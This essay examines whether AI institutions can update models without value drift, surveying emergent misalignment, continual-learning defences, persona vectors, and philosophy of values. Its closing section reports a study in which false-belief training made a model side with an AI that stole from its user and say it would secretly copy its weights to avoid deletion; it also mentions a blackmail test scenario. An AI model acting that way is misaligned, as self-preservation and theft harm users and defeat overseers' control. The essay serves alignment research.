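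An institution would probably face worse effects than most experiments show, because the experiments are small. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment in stronger models, but many of the other studies used models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Most also tested only a single update. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that damage to safety compounds when a model adapts to one field after another, and an agency that updated its model every year would make 300 updates in three centuries.

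Slow drift would also be hard to measure. Even published rates depend heavily on the questions. In Betley and colleagues' tests, one model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. If the agency decides 1,000 cases a day, that difference would mean five more bad decisions a day, and a test with a few hundred questions would probably miss it.

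## Can a weight update be limited to knowledge and skills?

An agency that might not notice slow drift after an update has good reason to prevent it beforehand. Researchers have long worked on a related problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, sort the traditional remedies into penalties on changing important weights, separate parameters for new knowledge, and replay, which mixes old training examples with new ones.

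Most of this work aims to preserve performance on earlier tasks. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also aims to preserve values, by requiring that the model's drift from its original alignment stay below a set tolerance as it learns each new task. Someone has to decide how to measure that drift, and a method can only protect what the measure covers.

### Penalties for moving away from the old model

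Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets every weight change but makes it costly to change the important ones. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new material, $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's answers on old material respond to a small change in that weight. If the answers hardly respond, $F_i$ is close to zero and the weight can move freely.

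In the model with two weights, the first determines how firmly the model insists on surprise inspections. Suppose $\lambda F_1$ is 100 and the new data keep pushing this weight down with a gradient of 3. The weight settles where the penalty balances the push, at $3/100 = 0.03$ below its old value. If the push is 30, it settles 0.3 below. The penalty therefore makes the weight harder to change, but strong enough pressure from the new data will still move it far from its old value.

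Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, observed this failure in Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a small grid of ice without falling into holes. They trained agents on one lake, retrained them on another with the holes in different places, and then tested them on the first again. Without protection, the agents crossed the first lake safely only 10% of the time. With EWC, they did so 60% of the time. Both groups had learned the second lake perfectly. The experiment tests whether agents keep a known safe behaviour, which is closer to values than what most tests of forgetting measure, but the behaviour is very simple.

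The KL penalty restricts a model's outputs instead of its weights. It left a good deal of drift in the experiments of Elcock and colleagues. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested it on something much closer to values. They fine-tuned models on harmful code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, then asked them general questions to see whether their character had changed. The KL penalty was quite effective at preventing this broad change.

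The penalty also made some harmless tasks harder to learn. The models did poorly on an invented arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. Similarly, if the treaty's members reversed an old exemption, the correct new answers would be the ones furthest from the old model's, so the penalty would make them the hardest to learn.

The protection may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment general. Kaczér and colleagues also calculate the penalty on the training examples, so it does not directly restrict what the model does with other inputs. If an agency trained a model on shipping records, for example, the penalty would directly hold the model close to its old answers only on shipping records.

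Replay gave the best overall results in their comparison. The team took ordinary, harmless examples and picked those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. An answer with an average loss of 1 under the aligned model and 3 under the misaligned ones scores about $(3-1)/1 = 2$, and high-scoring examples go into the training data. The team filtered out refusals because too many of them made the models' other answers less coherent. An agency could copy this method by keeping a collection of deliberately corrupted models for comparison, but it would guard best against the kinds of corruption in that collection.

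### New facts in separate parameters

Another approach is to freeze the original weights and add new ones. The most common version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-one adapter, the smallest possible, contains 8,192. An operator can restore the original model exactly at any time by removing the adapter.

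But the model's behavior can still change when $W$ is frozen, because every answer now depends on $W + BA$. Kaczér and colleagues report that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with rank-one adapters in only a few layers, in models as small as half a billion weights. So a small addition can make a model broadly misaligned even if its original weights are intact. The agency's founders could verify that the original file was unchanged and still have a corrupt enforcement AI.

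Adapters also have relatively little capacity. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to combine a large capacity with small updates in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. In a language model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one middle layer with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up a few dozen slots in each of four parallel searches and combines their contents. An update changes only some of the slots that the new text uses, and everything else in the model stays frozen.

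The hard part is choosing the slots. When the team updated every slot that the new text used, the model still forgot a lot, because some of those slots also did general work such as handling grammar. They therefore scored each slot by its share of lookups on the new text, multiplied by

$$\log\frac{1001}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use it. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero, however busy it is. A slot with 1% of the lookups that appears in only nine batches scores $0.01 \times \log(1001/10) \approx 0.046$. In the main test, only the 500 highest-scoring slots changed at each step.

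The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, and the team then tested it on a different set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with sparse memory, although the model learned as much with sparse memory. This is a large improvement in retaining knowledge, but the team tested only question answering and similar abilities. They also used a base model, which has not gone through the training that gives a chatbot its character, so it had few values that the updates could have changed.

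The scoring could even work against an institution, because it treats slots that the model rarely uses on ordinary text as the safest to overwrite. Slots that help the model recognise a disguised nerve-agent order would be used rarely on ordinary text and often on the agency's case files, so they could be among the first to change. Adding many cases about the ban to the background text should help, but only with the kinds of case that someone thought to add.

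An institution with an existing model would also have to rebuild it first. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes how to do this with Qwen-2.5-0.5B by replacing some of the model's layers with memory layers, then training the model further to recover the abilities it lost. That recovery training would itself be an update that needs checking, so it would be better to add the memory layers before the original round of testing.

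Google's sleep framework goes further, moving what a model has learned from quickly changing parts into more permanent ones. Google Research announced it on 27 October 2026 in *The sleep framework*, and Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Language Models Need Sleep*. Some layers update often and others rarely. In a periodic sleep phase, the model switches on unused parameters in a slower layer and trains them to reproduce what a faster layer has learned. The older parameters stay stable, so the new knowledge overwrites less of what the model already knew. The model then "dreams" by writing its own practice material and training on it. Reinforcement learning rewards a dream if training on it improves the model's performance.

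One test measured how well a model could answer questions about passages it had studied when the passages were no longer in its context.

| Method | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own training data | 46.7 | 43.2 |
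| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain came from dreaming. The method also raised Qwen3-8B's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8 to 79.2, and it beat EWC on three tests of learning new categories in sequence. These experiments tested learning and retention but not values. A weapons agency should be especially careful with the dreaming stage, because the model chooses its own lessons without human supervision. The reward depends only on whether its performance improves, so a dream that made the enforcement AI better at chemistry and slightly more lenient would receive the full reward.

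### Changing one fact at a time

Some updates need to change very little. If a trading company gets a new owner, the agency may want to correct that fact alone. Rank-One Model Editing, published in 2022, does this by treating a layer as a lookup table. An input $k$ stands for the company, and the layer's output $Wk$ carries what the model knows about it. To make the output $v$ instead, a simplified version of the method sets

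$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Inputs at right angles to $k$ give the same output as before. But if a similar company's input has the same length as $k$ and a cosine of 0.6 with it, that company's output changes by 60% as much as the edited company's. The full method uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce these unintended changes. Choosing which layer to edit is also difficult. Ji (2026) reports in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* that Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact with a standard tracing method did not reveal which layer was best to edit.

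Ordinary training on a single text also causes spill. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* by training a model on one text at a time from Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 texts. After training on a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, a model began to give vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin. The score for this effect is the average factor by which the word becomes more likely in unrelated sentences. If the model's probability for "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.01% to 1%, that sentence contributes a factor of 100.

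The spread could be predicted before training from the probability the model gave the key word in its new context. It was large when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and small when it was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The team then found two ways to reduce the unwanted spread by 50% to 95% while the model still learned the text. One rewrites the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually. The other discards the largest weight changes and keeps the smaller ones.

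The agency could use the same prediction to flag risky training texts. The model would assign a very low probability to a report that smugglers hid a nerve-agent ingredient in a shipment of shampoo, and training on it could make the model treat all hairdressers as suspicious. But the Outlandish study measures the probabilities of words such as "vermilion", and it mostly examines one text at a time. It does not test whether these methods would stop a model from becoming more lenient or dishonest, and a text can make a model more lenient without containing an improbable word.

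### Steering around protected directions

If an institution could measure its AI's values with a score $V$, it could remove from each update the part that would change that score. For a training gradient $\nabla L$, the corrected gradient is

$$g = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla V}{\nabla V \cdot \nabla V}\,\nabla V.$$

In the two-weight example, $\nabla L = (3,1)$ and $\nabla V = (1,0)$. The correction removes $(3,0)$ from $\nabla L$ and leaves $(0,1)$. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move by $(0,-0.1)$ instead of $(-0.3,-0.1)$. To first order, $V$ no longer changes, but the loss falls by only $0.1 \times 1^2 = 0.1$, a tenth of the 1.0 it would have fallen without the correction.

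The share of learning lost is the square of the cosine between the two gradients, which here is 0.9. In a large network, this share would usually be far smaller for any single direction. With a cosine of 0.02, close to what Nadaf measured, the loss is 0.04%. But an institution would have to protect many directions, and the losses add up. Protecting a thousand directions at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.02, would remove 40% of the learning.

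The loss of ability is greatest if values and abilities depend on the same directions, and there is evidence that they do. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful material and removed the part of the update that lay along those directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and reduced mathematical ability less.

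Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are simply the ones in which training has the most effect, whether it makes a model more useful or more harmful. They tested only linear subspaces, so a more complicated boundary between safety and ability could still exist, but a linear projection would not find it.

Projection has another weakness, because $\nabla V$ is correct only at the weights where someone calculated it. Suppose that $V$ depends on the changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the two weights as

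$$\Delta V = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2.$$

At the start, $\nabla V$ is still $(1,0)$, so the projection allows the second weight to move. One step of 0.1 lowers $V$ by 0.005. Ten such steps, all corrected with the original $\nabla V$, move the weight ten times as far but lower $V$ by 0.5, which is a hundred times as much.

The path of training can also bend towards the protected directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse a model that trains without any projection but whose first step is harmless, because its gradient is nearly at right angles to the directions that matter for safety. After a short training time $t$, the change in the weights is approximately

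$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g,$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the training loss at the start and $\nabla g$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term points away from the sensitive directions. The second can point into them, so movement along them grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with $t^4$. Training for twice as long would do 16 times as much damage, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to hold for a while and then collapse.

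Springer and colleagues prove this collapse only under certain conditions, although they call it inevitable. Safety must depend sharply on a small number of directions, and the curvature must push training towards them. The main proof also assumes that the model starts out perfectly aligned. In Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the team confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They could not measure the curvature because the calculation takes too much compute, so they have not directly tested the fourth-power law. A simpler score, based on how much an update overlaps with the sensitive directions, separated most of the dangerous datasets from harmless ones when the whole model was trained, but it worked less well with LoRA.

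The argument is strongest against a defence that chooses its protected directions only once. An institution could recalculate them every few steps, which would catch much of the bending. This would take more computing, and in large models the calculation is itself approximate. The team estimated the sensitive directions from 100 safe answers.

Filtering the training data for conflicts with safety is not enough either. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that data without such conflicts damaged safety about as much as data with them. The model's internal representation of safety survived the training, but the training damaged the late layers, which turn that representation into a refusal. After an update, an enforcement AI could therefore recognise internally that an order is suspicious and still approve it.

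### A guarantee for small worlds

All the methods described so far reduce the risk of unwanted change but don't rule it out. Anisimov and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit. *SafeAdapt* calculates a range around each weight's old value such that any combination of weights within these ranges gives a safe agent. It lets training change the weights freely within their ranges and, after every step, moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

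The method proves that the box is safe by checking every situation in which some action would be dangerous. For each one, it calculates the lowest total probability that any weights in the box could give to the safe moves, and it accepts the box only if that minimum is always high enough. Suppose three of the four available moves are safe. If the agent gives them a total probability above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe move has less than 1/4, so an agent that always takes its most probable move will take a safe one.

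In Frozen Lake, this kept agents safe on the old lake every time, compared with 60% of the time for EWC. The agents learned the new lake just as well, except on the largest grid, eight by eight squares, where they did slightly worse. The proof covers only safety, and the box may contain no weights that make an agent good at the new task.

The same researchers' CertAlign, presented at ICML 2026, extends the idea from safety to the old task's behaviour in general. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli report that only CertAlign, of the methods tested, preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice while still learning something new. The experiments covered Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing simulation.

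*SafeAdapt*'s proof needs a finite set of situations and a rule that labels every unsafe action. A four-by-four lake has only 16 squares, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and many of the agency's case files would be longer. A program could perhaps cover large groups of inputs, but it would still need the rule. Founders who could write a complete rule for when an enforcement AI's decision undermines the ban would have already solved most of the problem. The method could suit a narrow component, such as a controller for laboratory valves.

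### Do values occupy a separate part of the network?

Protecting values would be much easier if they had their own place in the network. Persona vectors, which Chen and others introduced in 2025, can look like evidence that they do. To find the vector for malice, researchers have a model answer the same questions twice, once instructed to be evil and once instructed to be helpful. They then subtract one set of average activations from the other, as with the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues did this for 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic".

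These vectors carry information about a model's character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training data that moved a model's activations further along the "evil" vector produced more malicious behaviour afterwards. An institution could watch for this movement during an update and stop the update if the movement grew too large.

Researchers can also use a persona vector to prevent the change. In preventive steering, they add the evil vector to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. The training data would otherwise push the weights towards malice, but the added vector already supplies it, so training changes the weights less. Kaczér and colleagues found that this prevented broad misalignment very well when models learned from examples. When models learned by reinforcement, it could stop them from learning the task at all, which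 suggests that malice is not neatly separate from ability.

A direction in a network's activations can track a trait even if the trait is also stored elsewhere. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions of a network, but the activations could still differ on average. Nadaf's experiment suggested that a direction in the activations also does not identify which weights to protect.

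Ji's study, from November 2026, shows what real separation looks like. Ji built a small model that recommends one of two community workshops. One part of it reads the descriptions and works out how many people each workshop would help and whether the organisers have promised to run it. A separate part gives each workshop a score,

$$\text{score} = n + w,$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $w$ is the weight of the promise. In the trained model, $w$ was about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. A promised workshop for three people would score 15, so it would lose only to an unpromised workshop for 16 or more.

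Ji changed only these two numbers, to 2.5 and 4.5. The model then broke ordinary promises, as intended, in every test case where doing so helped at least three more people. It broke formal pledges in 83.3% of the cases where doing so helped at least five more people. In the remaining cases, it misread a room number as the number of people. Its accuracy on factual questions did not change.

The weapons agency might instead retrain the part of the model that reads and freeze the numbers that express the agency's priorities. Ji's design would allow this because it keeps the two separate from the start. Ji leaves open whether anyone could find such numbers in an ordinary language model, and the experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues give little reason to expect it. Even in Ji's model, the effect of the frozen numbers depends on what the reading part passes to them. If an update taught that part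 to count people in dozens, an ordinary promise would outweigh 144 people instead of 12. This raises the question of whether facts and values can be separated at all.

### Situations that nobody tested

An earlier experiment in the same study shows how easily a test can mislead. Ji took a model that kept its promises and tried to make it favor the larger group instead. Ji copied the weights that the model used to answer "Which option helps more people?" into the place where it made recommendations. When tested on conflicts between keeping a promise and helping a larger group, the model went from choosing the larger group in 0% of cases to 100%, and its factual accuracy stayed perfect.

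Ji then scored the same answers against a subtler goal, under which the model should keep a promise if breaking it would help only one or two more people. The edited model failed every such case. The edit had changed which question the model answered, without teaching it to weigh promises against benefits. The original test could not reveal this because every conflict in it had the same kind of right answer.

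The protective methods have the same limitation, since each can succeed completely on its sample and still allow a change elsewhere. EWC estimates which weights are important from a sample of old material. The KL penalty compares answers on the training examples, sparse memory relies on a background text, and projection needs a score $V$ that someone calculates from a list of cases. *SafeAdapt* avoids this limitation only because its sample includes every dangerous situation in its small world.

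Even a large sample can miss a rare failure. Suppose an update makes the enforcement AI lenient in one kind of case, which makes up one in a million of its decisions. A random test of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing none of them. If the agency decides 1,000 cases a day, it will make about 110 million decisions in three centuries and meet this kind of case about 110 times. A wrong decision in any one of them could let a government build the weapon.

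The agency can improve its odds of detecting a change in values by testing rare and dangerous cases far more often than they occur, and by including cases where a plausible shortcut and the intended value lead to different decisions. It can also look for changes in the model's activations that do not yet affect any answer. But the founders can only write tests about weapons they know of or can imagine, and the agency updates its model because it expects weapons they could not foresee.

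## Can learning facts be separated from changing values, even in principle?

Methods for limiting updates fall short partly because today's networks hold knowledge and values in the same weights. A future design might keep them apart, as Ji's workshop recommender did with its two numbers for promises. The weapons agency could then let its systems learn everything about new chemistry without changing the part that contains the ban. But this would protect the ban only if learning a fact and changing a value are different things, and philosophers have disagreed about that for nearly three centuries.

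### The case for separation

The 18th-century philosopher David Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". He held that beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so having a particular belief never implies having a particular desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, gives the intuitive reason that two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if they want different things. For example, two inspectors may both know that a factory makes nerve gas, but one reports it while the other asks for a bribe.

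*The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) presents a strong version of Hume's view that makes two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire is among its premises. For example, an inspector who wants to prevent gas attacks will want to close a factory once she learns what it makes. On this view, if closing the factory served nothing she already wanted, no facts about it could reason her into wanting to close it.

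A designer can build this structure into an artificial agent. The agent stores the probability $P(s \mid a)$ that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$, and a utility function $U$ that scores every outcome. It then picks the action with the highest expected score:

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s).$$

Let $U$ be 1 if the weapons ban holds and 0 if it fails. If the agent thinks the ban has an 80% chance of holding with surprise inspections and a 60% chance with announced ones, it will choose surprise inspections. Suppose it then learns that governments have begun to expel inspectors who arrive unannounced, which lowers its estimate for surprise inspections to 50%. It rightly switches to announced inspections, and only $P$ has changed. The same switch in the enforcement AI from the earlier examples could have been a symptom of drift.

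In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked whether agents like this would need a special institution to keep them stable. Finnveden replied that preserving their goals would only require storing the "values-file" with enough redundancy and error correction, and that most of the precautions against drift would then be irrelevant. But he had mostly been imagining systems without such a file, since human values seem to be spread over many habits of thought.

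Humans may be a misleading example, though. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* lists hunger, ageing and social pressure among the things that change human values, and suggests that evolution produced this flexibility because it was useful. The habits that helped a child survive and eventually reproduce differed from those that helped a parent. If an AI explicitly pursued something very close to what its training rewards, it is much less clear why training would make it change its goals. But today's language models, like humans, don't contain an explicit utility function, and they learned from human writing.

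Hume's view also may not hold for AI, since Sinhababu defends it only as a truth about human psychology and thinks that other kinds of agent could violate it. On one rival theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) tentatively traces to Socrates, to desire something is to believe it good. If an agent worked that way, learning what is good would change what it wants, and nobody could separate its values from its beliefs.

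The philosopher David Lewis argued that this rival theory conflicts with standard decision theory. A simplified version of his argument uses two statements: $A$, that the agency inspects a certain factory, and $G$, that inspecting it would be good. If desire is belief, the agent must want $A$ exactly as much as it believes $G$. But finding out that $A$ is true does not change how desirable $A$ is, because the calculation of its desirability already assumed it. So finding out $A$ must not change the agent's belief in $G$ either:

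$$P(G \mid A) = P(G).$$

Ordinary learning can make this equation false. Suppose it holds at the start, with $A$ and $G$ each at 50% and independent, so that the four combinations of true and false have a 25% chance each. The agent then learns that at least one of the two statements is true, which leaves three combinations with a chance of one third each. $G$ is true in two of the three, so $P(G)$ is 2/3. $A$ is also true in two, but $G$ is true in only one of those, so $P(G \mid A)$ is 1/2 and the two probabilities are no longer equal. Several philosophers have answered Lewis by restating the theory, and the dispute is still open. His argument supports keeping $P$ and $U$ separate in an agent that follows the standard rules of decision theory, but no one has established that a language model follows them.

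Those rules assume that all possible states and actions can be listed in advance, which an institution meant to last for centuries cannot take for granted. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action require such a list. If an outcome is not on the list, $U$ gives it no score.

### When a goal's concepts no longer fit the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the crisis an agent faces when it adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal may have no clear meaning. For example, suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly separate objects. Its new model may not include atoms at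 all, which would leave its utility function intact but with nothing to apply to.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. For example, an enforcement AI whose only goal was to receive no reports of banned weapons could achieve it by closing the office that sends them.

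De Blanc proposes instead to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then to score it with the old utility function. If $\phi(o \mid s)$ is the probability that the translation assigns to old state $o$ for new state $s$, the new utility is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o).$$

The translation should make the two models agree as closely as possible. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give the same answer as predicting it directly in the new model. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both models should predict the same observations. De Blanc measures every mismatch with the KL divergence, adds them up, and uses a program to search for the pair of translations, one each way, with the smallest total.

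In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search, with probabilities rounded. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the old second cell.

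| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved, and the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor. The goal in the middle is preserved less well, because it makes the new third cell worth half as much as the second, which nobody decided. The models also match poorly there. Stepping right from the third cell always takes the agent to the fourth, but a prediction that passes through the old model gives the fourth cell a probability of only about 36%.

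De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. A language model has no explicit list of states for the search to start from. A more basic problem is that the method picks the translation that predicts best, which may not be one that preserves what the founders cared about.

Voting is a good example. Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution could preserve goals such as making future decisions democratically. Suppose the founders write "one person, one vote" into the charter of an AI electoral commission, and much later it becomes possible to run human minds as software and copy them. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post inviting suggestions for this situation, asks what happens to the principle when one person can be copied repeatedly. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital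 Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

In a town of 100 voters, 40 want a dam and 60 do not. One supporter makes 50 copies of herself. If every copy gets a vote, the dam wins 90 to 60. If each original person gets one vote however many copies exist, it loses 40 to 60. The commission could also divide her single vote equally among her and her 50 copies. The dam then loses by the same margin, but any copy who changes her mind moves 1/51 of a vote to the other side.

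The founders never had to choose between these rules. In their world, every person had one body, one past and a separate mind, so they did not need to say which of these entitled someone to a vote. De Blanc's method could match the 51 copies to 51 old-fashioned citizens, because each copy holds a job and occupies a home, or to one citizen, because they nearly always vote the same way. It would choose whichever match gave better predictions, but voting alike would not show that 50 of the copies have no right to vote.

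Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing a complex goal in a mind instead of a formula. Readers today cannot find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because those writers did not record enough of their views. An AI could spend years discussing borderline cases with an institution's founders and then answer for them after their deaths. This would help whenever the founders had an opinion that they left out of the charter. But if they had never thought about an issue, such as copied voters, the AI would have to extend their goal by its own judgement.

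### Aims that depend on facts

Even when its concepts hold up, an agent has many aims only because of what it believes. The electoral commission might forbid postal voting because it thinks criminals often intercept the ballots. If good evidence shows that this rarely happens, the commission should allow postal voting. On Hume's view this change doesn't threaten the commission's values, since it still wants honest elections and has only dropped a means it no longer needs. An institution that treated every such change as drift would be stuck with its founders' factual mistakes.

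Nobody can be sure which of an agent's aims are only means to other aims. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo distinguishes values, which an agent wants for their own sake, from strategies, which it will usually drop once they stop being useful, but he does not think motivations divide cleanly into the two. An AI that has defended the secret ballot for thirty years may see it as a protection against intimidation, or it may have come to value secrecy for itself. Both versions of the AI would make the same decisions as long as intimidation remained possible, so the founders would learn which one they had built only if something like a new technology made intimidation impossible. The first version would then give up the secret ballot, and the second would keep it.

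A network can also learn a fact without drawing the conclusions that should follow from it. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes training Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights on tens of thousands of documents that asserted a falsehood, such as that the result of a calculation depends on where it is done. The experimenter then read the models' beliefs from their activations, using a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the smaller model, related beliefs changed to match all three falsehoods tested. Training also strengthened the larger model's belief in all three, but its related beliefs clearly changed to match only one.

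The same training made the larger model distinguish less sharply between true and false statements in general. Before the training, it rated plainly true statements 0.88 higher on average than plainly false ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so false content may not be the whole cause. The models are small and the sets of test statements were short, but the results suggest two ways in which an update about postal fraud could go wrong. The commission's AI might accept the new evidence and still forbid postal votes, or it might become less reliable on unrelated subjects.

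### When one principle replaces many values

An agent can also change its values by thinking about them, without learning anything new about the world. Ngo calls this process value systematisation and compares it to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Unlike a new scientific theory, which has to fit the data, a new value only has to satisfy the agent's attachment to its old values, which Ngo calls conservatism, and the agent can give up some of that attachment for a simpler set of values. His clearest example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, even when this leads to conclusions most people reject.

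The electoral commission might begin with a commitment to equal votes, secret ballots, a free press and protection for minorities. On reflection, it could decide that all of these exist to make government do what well-informed citizens want. If it could predict those wishes more accurately than elections measure them, it might conclude that elections were expensive and inaccurate, and stop holding them. At every step, it would think it was understanding its purpose better.

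Ngo points out that a value is simple or complicated only relative to the concepts an agent uses to understand the world. To someone who doesn't believe in any god, "doing what God wants" is a bizarre thing to value. A new scientific concept, on the other hand, can make it easy to express a value that would once have taken pages to explain. A purely factual update could therefore give an agent the means to reorganise its values.

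Part of the dispute over Hume is whether reasoning alone can change basic desires. The philosopher Michael Smith, whose view Sinhababu rejects, holds that people create and destroy basic desires by asking whether those desires fit into a coherent whole. Smith thinks that believing a fully rational person would want something can be enough to make a rational person want it. On Sinhababu's account, the reasoning would need to start from a desire, perhaps a desire for coherence. If that is also true of AI, a designer might prevent systematisation by building agents that don't care whether their values are coherent. But Ngo describes how systematisation could happen without reasoning. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it could merge several values into one even when the agent isn't thinking about its values.

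Systematisation may be weak in AI. Ngo knew of no AI that had clearly systematised even its beliefs. He expects early AGIs to be more attached to their existing values than humans are, because large networks have less need to save space. He also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. An AI that values resources in general, but is trained only where money is the sole resource, may end up valuing just money.

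Limiting how far the weights can move would be poor protection against either process. As Ngo notes, a change could leave most of an agent's goals in place and alter only which are ends and which are means. A commission that valued elections as an end might have nearly the same weights as one that used them as a means of measuring public opinion.

### A new belief about AI

An experiment from 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify a change after it has happened. A researcher in a project programme run by BlueDot, an AI safety course provider, invented a finding from the year 2027. In this fiction, a Machine Cognition Consortium examines fourteen leading AI systems with lasting memory and concludes that eleven are moral persons, meaning that their interests make genuine claims on the people who use them. The researcher generated 6,903 documents that took the finding for granted, such as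 news articles and patent claims, and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the full set three times. Tests of how deeply a model holds a belief showed that the finding was easy to implant.

The researcher then asked 50 questions about an invented case from 2028, in which an AI took money from its user's bitcoin wallet and said that it deserved payment for degrading work. Another model judged whose side each answer took. The original Qwen's answers hardly ever sided with the AI, while 38% of the fine-tuned version's did. The effect was largest when the original model had a description of the Consortium's finding in its context. The researcher suspects that the fine-tuned model drew on the finding only when something cued it, such as a mention of the date. For an institution, this means that a new fact in a frozen model's context can change its moral judgements just as readily as fine-tuning can.

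The researcher also used an automated auditing tool, in which one AI questions the model for up to 30 turns and another scores its conduct. The tool ran about five conversations in each of seven scenarios. In interviews about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model behaved very differently from the original. In one, it called itself a moral person and said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion, although it still thought disabling its own shutdown would be wrong. In five workplace scenarios, including one in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, it behaved much like the original. The seventh scenario was of little use because the model kept inventing software tool results.

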